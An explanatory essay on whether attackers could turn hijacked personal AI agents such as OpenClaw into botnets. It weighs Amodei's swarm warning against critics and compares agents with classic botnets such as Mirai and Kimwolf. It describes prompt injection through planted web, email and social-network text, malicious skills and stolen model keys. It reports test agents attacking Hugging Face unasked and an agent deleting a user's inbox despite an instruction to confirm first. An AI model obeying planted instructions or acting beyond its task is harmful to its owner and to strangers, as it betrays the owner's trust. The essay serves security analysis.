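# The threat of botnets built from hijacked personal AI agents

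## What personal agents are and what hijacking them would mean

A personal agent is an AI assistant that a private user runs and that can act on the user's files, accounts and computer. Unlike a chatbot, which might draft an email, a personal agent can also send it, file the reply and run whatever program the task needs. Many people have installed such agents since late 2025. Security researchers have warned that attackers could take over large numbers of them, instead of building their own, and use them against other people. A hijacked agent is a personal agent that follows an attacker's instructions while its owner still pays for it and appears to control it. The operator is the person or group directing the attack.

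### OpenClaw, the usual example

Most of the public discussion concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Reports from its first months call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. The owner writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described it managing inboxes and calendars, running programs and browsing the web, often without being asked.

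The program and the model behind it usually run on different computers. Axios' *The bot population bomb* explained that people typically run OpenClaw on their own computers, and that it calls on bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek to carry out tasks. The program sends the owner's request, along with any background it has collected, to a model provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page or running a command. The program uses the tool and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the task is done.

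Each round costs money because it requires inference, which means running a model to get output. According to OpenClaw's *API usage and costs*, every reply or tool call runs on the provider the owner has chosen. The provider bills the owner through a subscription or through a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The same bill would include any work an attacker slipped in. OpenClaw shows the owner token counts and estimated costs, but it calculates them from session records on the owner's machine, not from the provider's invoice. Someone on a flat monthly plan might notice only that the allowance ran out early.

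Some owners avoid provider fees. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* describes running the agent on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and use without a provider. The owner pays for hardware and electricity instead, and no outside company sees what the owner asks the agent to do.

The program is useful because its permissions are broad. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists passwords and other credentials, browser history and cookies, and all files and folders on the system among the things it needs to work as designed. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns owners that the assistant can execute arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services and, given access to a messaging channel, message anyone. In the default setup for a single trusted user, commands run without asking for approval,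 which the developers say is intentional. A sandbox, which would confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the machine, is off unless the owner turns it on.

An owner may have little control over an agent even when no attacker is involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox en masse. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security.

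Strangers usually cannot give an agent orders just by contacting it. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a standard installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. Some installations are exposed instances, which anyone can reach from the public internet. McKerchar's *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* cites a count of over 30,000, though an exposed instance has not necessarily been taken over. An attacker may not need a direct connection, because the agent routinely reads text that strangers wrote.

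### Why text can act as a command

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for instructions. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* says that such text can arrive in search results, web pages, emails, documents, attachments and pasted logs, and that the danger remains even if only the owner can message the agent.

The weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older problem. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless websites executed them. Programmers largely ended this by making the database treat form entries as data. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model's instructions and the text it reads arrive as one sequence of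 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. If a recruiter's system feeds a model a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the system to approve the application, nothing inside the model marks that line as data rather than an instruction.

Developers label the parts of the sequence, so that a web page carries a different tag from the user's request, but models don't reliably follow these labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label. The paper measured this confusion inside the models and compared it with the results of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully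 preventable, and that designers should limit what a fooled model can do.

Published attack success rates vary widely, partly because each test uses different attacks and scoring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The owner of a hijacked agent would be in a similar position. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across models.

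Some newer systems do much better. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, it reported, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries, down from 5.5% for the previous model. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attacks on three recent Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent failed. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, welcomed that result in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described a kind of attack he doubted the safeguards could catch.

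Any one malicious page probably poses little risk to an owner whose agent runs the newest model. But a botnet operator wants many agents and does not care which ones. Text that fails against 99 agents in 100 could still hijack a thousand if 100,000 read it. The actual number is harder to predict, because agents running the same model will tend to resist or give way together, and a single fix by the provider could protect all of them. Not everyone runs the newest model, though. OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller and older models are still markedly easier to steer, and advise against using them for agents that have tools.

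### Willison's three conditions

Whether a fooled agent does much damage depends on what else it can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

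An agent that meets all three conditions can read an attacker's instruction, collect the owner's secrets and send them to the attacker. Willison recommends removing one of the three, usually the ability to send data out, because no filter can reliably stop an attacker who keeps rephrasing the instruction. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available to personal accounts in June 2026, follows this approach by limiting outbound network requests. This is hard to do with personal agents. An email assistant has private data and untrusted content in the same inbox, and it would be much less useful if it couldn't send anything.

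Willison was writing about theft from the agent's owner. Using the agent to attack someone else requires less, because the attacker only needs a way to get instructions to the agent and a way for the agent to act on other systems. Keeping every secret off the machine protects the household from theft of those secrets, but the agent could still send messages or probe websites for an attacker. Restricting what the agent can do on the network helps both the owner and everyone else.

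Palo Alto Networks proposed adding lasting memory as a fourth condition. OpenClaw retains exchanges from weeks or months ago, so an instruction in a forwarded message may take effect long after the agent reads it. This seems to matter more for a botnet than for theft, because a botnet operator needs the agent to keep obeying, whereas a thief needs it to obey only once.

### Botnets and command and control

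A botnet is a set of computers taken over without their owners' consent and controlled by one operator. The computers usually keep working normally for their owners, while the operator can use their combined computing power and internet connections and act from many other people's IP addresses.

Command and control is the channel through which an operator directs a botnet. Defenders try to find and cut this channel because without it the operator cannot give the compromised machines new orders. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a recent botnet that broke into poorly secured servers and was controlled by its operators through the messaging service Telegram.

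### Four things that reports run together

Headlines about AI and botnets cover different kinds of events, which an invented household can help tell apart. Ines and Paul keep a small computer in the hallway that runs a personal agent, which sorts their mail, pays bills and books travel. They pay a model provider every month.

Suppose the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and begins to follow them. It still gives Ines train times when she asks, but between errands for the couple it writes deceptive messages to people they have never met. The model the couple pay for is now planning a stranger's work, and there may be no new program on the computer for a virus scanner to find. The threat considered here is a botnet of agents hijacked in this way and directed through their own models. Its operator would gain capable assistants already signed in to people's accounts, which ordinary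 malware does not supply.

According to Krebs on Security, penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly said that an outsider who reached a misconfigured OpenClaw control page could message the owner's contacts in the owner's name and filter what the owner sees. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that researchers found nine popular AI platforms susceptible to an attack that exploits models' false answers and could be used to set up a botnet. The finding concerns a possible use of the attack, not a botnet observed in operation.

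Now suppose instead that Paul downloads a skill, an add-on that gives the agent a new ability, from a public marketplace. It is advertised as a recipe organiser, but it also installs a password-stealing program on his computer. The attacker then no longer needs the agent, because the program would keep running even if Paul deleted the agent. The agent served only as a way to install ordinary malware, which ordinary security tools have a fair chance of finding. Criminals already do this. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported two skills that installed password-stealing programs on Mac computers. McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, noted others that opened hidden remote access, and added that attackers were discussing how to use skills to support botnet campaigns. Such a botnet would have the same entry route and the same victims as the agent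 botnet, but its members would be computers running the operator's software.

In another version, somebody copies the key to the couple's model account. Their agent still works normally and their files are untouched, but their bill rises because a stranger is running models on their account. This is called LLMjacking, which means using someone else's model access or hardware without permission, so that the victim pays for inference. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated the exposure of model keys as a critical threat in its analysis of OpenClaw. The key alone doesn't give the thief access to the couple's home network or inbox.

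Finally, the couple may only be a target. A stranger's agent, running on the stranger's own account, tries weak passwords on their router. In this case, the attacker built or rented the agent. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker of modest skill who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes someone who told Google's command-line agent that he was an authorised security tester and used it to assemble a small botnet. Both cases show what agents can do for attackers, but neither involved taking over anyone's assistant.

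Some real cases fall between these categories. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) describes a botnet, found by ThreatDown, whose operators broke into servers and installed an agent of their own choosing. In another case, which began in January 2026, an attacker used prompt injection and several other flaws to tamper with an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Thousands of systems then received a copy of OpenClaw with full system access. The attacker had added an unwanted agent to these machines rather than taking over an assistant their owners already relied on.

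## The warning of an agent botnet and the case against it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the warning that brought AI botnets into the general news. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm, a large group of agents working at the same time towards a shared goal, might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His warning did not concern hijacked assistants. The essay appeared on 12 September, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), so the 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027.

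### How Amodei reached the forecast

Amodei wrote the essay to persuade AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in July, while OpenAI was testing a swarm of its agents for hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, an AI company nobody had asked them to attack.

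Amodei granted that the July attack hurt nobody and cost little. But he thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment, meaning a similar tendency to pursue aims its makers did not intend, could have caused catastrophic damage. He forecast that a swarm able to hold a very large botnet might exist within a year if capabilities keep rising quickly and the misalignment remains. He expected some readers to blame one careless company, and answered that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

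Amodei's claim is about what a swarm could do. He gave no probability for the event and did not specify which computers the botnet would contain.

He was also writing about agent swarms in general, not hijacked personal agents. The agents in his example belonged to an AI company, and no outsider was directing them. The swarm itself would operate a botnet made up of other people's computers. If someone hijacked the agent in Ines and Paul's hallway, a human would operate the botnet and the couple's agent would be part of it. Such a hijacking doesn't depend on misalignment, because an agent can do an operator's work simply by mistaking planted text for its owner's wishes. But the operator would get whatever models ordinary people pay for, while an AI company's swarm might run on a more capable, unreleased model.

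Amodei's remedy suits his own scenario better than this one. The first step of his plan gives outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Franzen reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company might notice its own agents attacking strangers, but they would be poorly placed to notice a criminal planting instructions for household assistants.

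### Damage without a takeover

Some security professionals took a more modest version of the danger seriously. Sabin (2026) gathered reactions for Axios three days after the essay, in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" because the agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers.

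The reasoning is that a supplier's program already runs on its customers' machines, and many of those machines install its updates automatically, so one break-in at the supplier can reach all of them. Ortutay (2026) recalled in an Associated Press story, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that a cybersecurity firm's faulty update in 2024 stopped flights and took down services at hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world. That was an accident, and nobody gained control of the affected machines, but it shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. The tampered update of the coding assistant Cline, which put OpenClaw on thousands of systems, was deliberate but smaller in scale.

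Madduluri's argument makes large damage more plausible, but it is less clear that such damage would require a botnet, since one skilled team can also break into a supplier. A large number of agents would mainly add attempts, and Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, argued that the number of attempts matters most. He told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

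Nelson's point applies well to hijacked agents. A human intruder who spends a week on each target has to choose targets carefully. An operator with thousands of agents that cost nothing to run can accept many failures. But failures leave traces, such as rejected logins and strange messages, which defenders can use to recognise the next attempt. A clumsy swarm would probably be better at causing a few days of disruption than at keeping the lasting hold that Amodei described.

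Attackers already use agents in groups. In the week before Sabin's article, researchers at Google and Anthropic described state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. The article also mentions a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which researchers at the firm Calif built with help from AI models. It could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The worm suggests that attackers can now build such tools faster, but it is not an example of agents running a botnet.

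### Doubts about the missing steps

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, considered a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. The internet runs across many separate networks and technologies, and a flaw in one product usually doesn't expose the others. Dhamani told Sabin it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally.

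The answer matters because an operator who controlled one computer in a hundred might be able to knock major services offline but would still be very far from controlling the internet. "Persistent" is just as vague, since it could describe a botnet that survives a week of cleanup or one that nobody ever manages to remove. Dhamani's objection is strong against the most literal reading of the forecast but fairly weak against Madduluri's version, in which a few suppliers are enough.

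Greg Notch, technology chief at the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He objected that people can invent any number of science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they get "from the concept to reality". Sabin similarly noted that Amodei gave few specifics, and added that the agents in July were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous activity) switched off.

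The complaint is fair, because getting from the July attack to a persistent botnet would require agents to break into an enormous number of machines and keep their access while owners restarted and updated them. The agents would also have to continue obtaining inference after their developer noticed, and find new ways to communicate whenever defenders closed the old ones. A defender of the forecast could reply that faster progress will give agents the abilities they need for each step, and that anyone who waits for a full demonstration will wait too long. That is a reason to prepare, but it gives little help in estimating how likely all the steps are to succeed together.

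In *Some of All Fears*, the commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) called the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable" and objected to their assumption that people will be powerless to intervene or to use technology to defend themselves. He also pointed out that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers had thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that in 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

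The charge that Amodei's warning is unfalsifiable is about half right. He named an event and a date, which is more than many warnings offer, but an uneventful 2027 would not disprove a claim that a swarm "could be capable" of something. His record is a reason to discount his confidence, though it doesn't affect whether strangers can hijack a personal agent. Sharp's remark about intervention seems more useful. Owners, software makers and model providers would all react to a growing botnet, and an estimate of its size that ignores their reactions will be too high.

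Other critics disputed that the July agents had gone rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a test environment with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the episode negligence. Sharp could imagine agents one day roaming the internet and scamming people to pay for their computing, but was not convinced that they would ever have malicious intentions of their own.

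These replies count against Amodei's argument, which starts from misalignment. They have much less force against hijacking, where the malicious aims belong to the botnet's operator. An agent that has no aims of its own and simply carries out the instructions it finds would suit that operator very well.

### Where the computing comes from

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an AI botnet's dependence on models is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." Ordinary botnets hijack vulnerable devices and then cost little to run, whereas a swarm of agents needs models that use computing power at every step. Lee said an attacker could use a commercial model, whose provider can monitor the activity and cut it off, or an open-weight model, which has no provider to intervene but leaves the attacker to pay for the computing.

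Some attackers have already chosen the second option. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that in a number of cases malicious users switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The first half of Lee's leash does hold some people back, but they may then face only the second half, the cost of computing. A bill large enough to stop a teenager would hardly matter to a state agency.

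John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, went further and doubted that the strongest models could spread at all. He told Ortutay that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Defenders might then shut it down in one place only to see it appear in another country. But today's most capable models need massive data centres to run, and few places in the world could host them. A household computer in a botnet could not hold a copy of such a model, let alone run it fast enough to be useful.

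Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gave the same reporter the opposite view. He suggested that an AI system could arrange with a cloud computing company to run on its hardware, where the system's developer could no longer switch it off. Either the system would pay for the service itself, or the people paying "just don't know that you're there".

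Thickstun and Aguirre may both be right, because a botnet does not need a copy of the model on every machine. A few copies in rented data centres could direct many ordinary compromised computers, which would need no more computing power than those in any other botnet. This weakens Thickstun's objection to Amodei's scenario but strengthens Lee's, since the few data centres hosting the models would be obvious places to cut the botnet off.

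### What hijacking changes

Lee, Thickstun and Aguirre all assume that the attacker, or a runaway AI system, has to find somewhere to run a model. A hijacked personal agent already has a model running, usually in a provider's data centre and at the agent owner's expense. An operator who hijacked ten thousand such agents would not have to host any models. This greatly weakens Thickstun's objection and the part of Lee's about the cost of computing.

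| Where the model runs | Who pays for inference | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| With a provider, on the operator's account | The operator | The provider |
| On hardware the operator owns or rents, with an open-weight model | The operator | The company renting out the hardware, if there is one |
| With a provider, on the account of a hijacked agent's owner | The owner | The provider or the owner |
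| On the owner's computer, with an open-weight model | The owner | The owner |

The operator's saving has limits. An allowance that lasts Ines and Paul a month would not support much hacking as well, and the couple would become suspicious if their agent kept running out. An operator would have to recruit more agents and give each one only a little of the work. It is also uncertain how readily agents would do it. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed their own agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in group chats on the workplace app Lark. They then sent requests from outside to test whether the agents would use their resources for an attacker's tasks.

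Hijacking also limits the operator's choice of models. The newest models resist prompt injection best, so the agents that can be hijacked through planted text will tend to run older or smaller models, which are also worse at difficult work. This matters a lot if the operator plans to break into well-defended software suppliers, as in Madduluri's scenario, but less if Nelson is right that adequate decisions are enough.

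The other part of Lee's objection becomes stronger. Whenever a hijacked agent decides what to do next, it sends the provider its recent context, which normally includes the planted instructions. The provider, which has the power to stop the work, would thus receive the operator's orders repeatedly, perhaps in nearly the same words from thousands of accounts. The makers of the routers and cameras in ordinary botnets usually have no comparable visibility or control. The provider would have some reason to hesitate, since the accounts belong to paying customers who have done nothing wrong and who use the same agent for their mail. Still, an operator who uses other people's accounts to avoid paying for computing also comes under the provider's supervision.

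An agent that runs on an open-weight model in its owner's home is outside that supervision, because no provider can see what it is doing. It would also cost the operator nothing. But Thickstun's limit applies again, because the model has to fit on household hardware. For now, the agents that are hardest to supervise from outside are likely to be among the less capable ones.

Dhamani's point about variety may also apply less to personal agents, because large numbers of owners have installed the same program and many of them use models from the same few companies. Planted text works on the model, so it may not matter much whether the agent runs on a Mac or a Windows machine. This similarity could make personal agents easier to recruit in bulk than the same number of unrelated devices, though it would not help anyone take over the entire internet, most of which has no personal agent on it.

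An operator could avoid interference from the model provider by no longer using the models. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) warns that attackers could use agents to gain remote control of their host computers, then combine those computers into a botnet for mining cryptocurrency or flooding websites with traffic. Neither activity requires a language model once the attacker controls the machine. But the operator would lose the capable assistants that distinguish an agent botnet from an ordinary one.

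### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement in September came from people responding to different claims. Hardly anyone disputes that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, and few of the critics quoted in the press would deny that a criminal could hijack some personal agents. Whether such agents could form a botnet worth worrying about depends on five questions, and the evidence is much better on some than on others.

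Recruitment comes first, because the other four hardly matter if an operator cannot gather many agents. The warning assumes large numbers, and this is one of the steps Notch would want to see. A test by the security company Zenity Labs provides some evidence. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the company's researchers got more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries to respond to content on Moltbook in under a week. The researchers stopped at a harmless signal, and an agent that answers a harmless request might still refuse a harmful one. A botnet also needs agents that keep obeying over time.

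Lee's argument and the hijacking scenario have opposite implications for cost. The owner of a hijacked agent pays for its inference, but the botnet's operator still has to find victims and replace those who notice. A botnet of unreliable personal agents may not be worth the trouble if an attacker can cheaply rent hardware to run an open-weight model, or buy a stolen key to someone's model account.

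The scenario Nelson warns of requires very little coordination, since thousands of agents could each try something and fail without knowing about one another, while Amodei's persistent botnet requires a great deal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they came from a single developer and were working on the same kind of test. Hijacked agents would be scattered across households and run on different models, and their owners would interrupt them with other requests.

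The September argument included little about attribution, although hijacking agents could make attacks much harder to trace. Fortune (2026) quoted the security researcher Nathan Hamiel on personal agents: "These systems are operating as 'you.'" If an agent signs in with its owner's passwords and writes from its owner's address, the victim's records will lead to the owner. The provider's records might show the text that gave the agent its orders, but perhaps not who planted it.

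Lee and Aguirre disagree most plainly about shutdown. Lee expects defenders to have a means of control over an AI botnet that they never had over earlier ones, while Aguirre imagines a system that nobody can shut down. Whether hijacked agents could be shut down depends on how many use a provider's model and how many run their own, and on whether the operator has left ordinary malware behind as a backup. Speed also matters, because a provider can stop an attack only after noticing it, and the agents Nelson describes would be working at machine speed until then.

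## The view that this is an ordinary botnet with a new way in

A third view, between Amodei's forecast and the objections to it, is that criminals probably will hijack personal agents but then carry on the businesses they already have, such as knocking websites offline for a fee, renting out other people's internet connections and stealing passwords. The agent would be one more way into a household, as the router with a factory-set password was ten years ago. The people who already fight botnets could then add agents to what they monitor, though they may be watching for the wrong signs if this view is mistaken.

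Nobody prominent seems to have set out this position in full. Sabin came closest, ending the Axios article on the September dispute by saying that AI is "not reinventing the tactics defenders already know well". That remark was about AI-assisted attacks in general. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* presents its subject as a new threat, but the uses it lists for the captured computers are ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and floods of traffic, all of which criminals were doing before personal agents existed.

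### What the National Cyber Security Centre reported

The best support for this view comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three of its officials, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, described a rise since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers had started using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. Developers built these programs for red teaming, in which friendly hackers attack an organisation to find holes in its defences.

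*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that agency officials considered attackers' AI frameworks faster and more thorough than human attackers working without them, quick to learn from failure and cheap to run at scale. But the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the harm ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

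The NCSC had expressed a similar view earlier in the autumn. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the agency's annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The frameworks belong to the attackers, who run them on cheap open-weight models or on access they buy from illegal resellers, so none of this concerns hijacked personal agents. The assessment supports the ordinary-botnet view only by comparison. An attacker with such a framework can choose the model and set everything up for hacking, yet the result so far has been old techniques carried out quickly. An agent that somebody else set up to book trains seems unlikely to come up with anything more unusual. That is a reasonable inference about technique, but a framework has to break in from outside, whereas Ines and Paul's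 agent is already signed in to their accounts.

The reassuring finding about prevention applies less well to personal AI agents. The officials were writing about weaknesses that organisations could have fixed, such as a forgotten key. Paul can install an update that closes a hole in his router, but if David C is right about prompt injection, no update will make Paul's agent immune to planted text.

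The officials also found the frameworks noisy, and therefore easy to detect, though they warned that future versions might be stealthier. The frameworks are noisy because they try to exploit everything a target has on the internet in quick succession. Hijacked agents doing the same job would probably be just as noisy, but agents that each sent three deceptive emails a day would make hardly any noise.

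The assessment may also soon be out of date. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two posts are compatible, since the November one describes what attackers had done, often with cheap models, and the December one describes what the two models could do in a test. But cheap models are improving too, so the finding that nothing was novel may not hold for attacks in 2027.

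### Mirai and Kimwolf

Mirai is the usual example of a botnet made of household devices. It spread from August 2016 by trying factory-set passwords on internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. Its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In October 2016 one such attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

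Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, but by then they had published its code and other people had built their own botnets from it. Variants of Mirai were still around in 2026, when *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) linked them to a large network of infected home devices.

Kimwolf is a recent counterpart. Krebs on Security (2026) traced it to an older botnet, Aisuru, whose infected devices were used to start it in October 2025. Kimwolf could infect devices inside a home network, which a firewall normally shields from outsiders. Court documents cited by Alaska Native News (2026) put its size at over a million devices, while Krebs on Security (2026) wrote of millions.

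The operators of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two similar botnets sold other criminals access to the infected devices, and some of the attackers demanded extortion payments, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices by March 2026. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly fifty times the peak of a well-known Mirai attack on a security journalist's website.

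In March 2026 American investigators seized domains and servers that controlled the four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. Sources told Krebs on Security that the other main suspect was 15. Newer botnets already copy Kimwolf's way of spreading and compete for the same vulnerable devices.

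The ordinary-botnet view fits this history well. Mirai got in through factory-set passwords and Kimwolf through a gap in the protection of home networks, and both then flooded websites with traffic. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes another botnet, XCPE, made up of television boxes that left the factory with malicious software on them. If criminals have changed how they get in this often without changing much else, personal agents could be just the next way in.

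But the uses of botnets have changed somewhat too. XCPE's operators made money from advertising fraud and by renting out the owners' internet connections, so that a stranger's traffic would appear to come from an ordinary home. Popa, another botnet of television boxes, did little except keep a connection open and relay traffic on demand, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026). Its customers used it to take over accounts and copy websites in bulk, among other things. Criminals sell access to a television box's internet connection and home IP address because those are mainly what make it useful to them. How they would use a hijacked agent probably also depends on what it is useful for.

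### A hijacked agent compared with a hijacked router

| | Classic botnets | Hijacked personal agents | Basis for the agent column |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator captures | Routers, cameras, television boxes | An assistant with access to its owner's files and accounts | Evidence: product documentation |
| What each unit can do | Send or relay traffic on command | Also read, write, sign in as the owner and interpret a goal | Evidence, partly from attackers' own agents |
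| Running cost and who bears it | A little electricity and bandwidth; the owner | Inference at every step; the owner | Evidence: how providers charge |
| Uniformity | Many near-identical devices with the same flaw | Often the same program, but with different models and permissions | Evidence: small tests |
| Reliability | Obeys any command that reaches it | May refuse, misunderstand or do the job badly | Evidence: controlled tests |
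| How long control lasts | Mirai: until a restart, often followed by reinfection. Popa: the network ran for four years | Unknown, probably shorter unless the operator adds ordinary malware | Reasoning |
| Visibility to third parties | Internet companies and victims see the traffic | The model provider can also see the orders, unless the model runs at home | Reasoning from how inference works |
| How the network ends | Authorities and companies seize its servers; many devices stay vulnerable | No known example; a provider might block accounts or change a model | Reasoning |

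The biggest difference is what each hijacked device or agent can do. A router in a botnet can flood any address the operator chooses, but it has no access to Ines's email and can't tell what kind of organization it is attacking. Her agent can read years of her email, work out which of her friends is expecting a payment, and write to that friend from her email account.

An agent can also work from a vague goal, whereas a Mirai operator had to specify the target and the type of flood. According to Johnson, Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave the model only rudimentary instructions. Ninety minutes later the agent had found a flaw and exploited it. The agent was the attacker's own, so the case is evidence of what agents can do, but not of which instructions a hijacked one would follow.

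A supporter of the ordinary-botnet view could answer that hijacked agents add no new crime. Criminals have been breaking into email accounts and deceiving the owners' friends for decades, and password-stealing programs already give them access to the same accounts. This is true, but a person used to have to read each victim's mailbox closely enough to deceive the victim's friends. Ten thousand hijacked agents could do that work at the same time, each in a different home.

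A botnet of hijacked agents could be called the old crime done faster and more cheaply, much as the National Cyber Security Centre described AI-assisted attacks. But the difference could matter a great deal to the people trying to stop it. A website's owner can pay a company to filter out a flood of traffic because it is huge and much of it looks alike. Ten thousand different messages, each from an address the recipient trusts, would be much harder to filter.

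A hijacked agent is a less reliable bot than a hijacked router. The router carries out the commands it receives, so a botnet's operator can count on nearly every router that is switched on. In the controlled tests in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, attacks succeeded in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and the attackers' goal. The same version of OpenClaw ran the researchers' code in four out of ten tries with one model and in all ten with another. Ten tries are too few for precise rates, but they suggest that two copies of the same program can behave quite differently.

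Refusals are also less of a problem for attackers who run their own agents. Johnson quoted Loui saying that, at worst, such attackers "can just start a new session and try, try again". An operator of hijacked agents would have to get planted text to the same agent again, and the agent might have told its owner about the first attempt.

Unreliability matters more for some jobs than for others. A flood works only if many machines send traffic at the same moment, so an operator whose agents refuse half the time loses about half the force of the attack. It matters less for fraud, because each letter can succeed or fail without affecting the others. This suggests that hijacked agents would be poor replacements for routers in the work routers already do. The ordinary-botnet view looks right for an operator who wants floods or rented connections, since that operator would do better to use the agent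 only once, to install ordinary malware.

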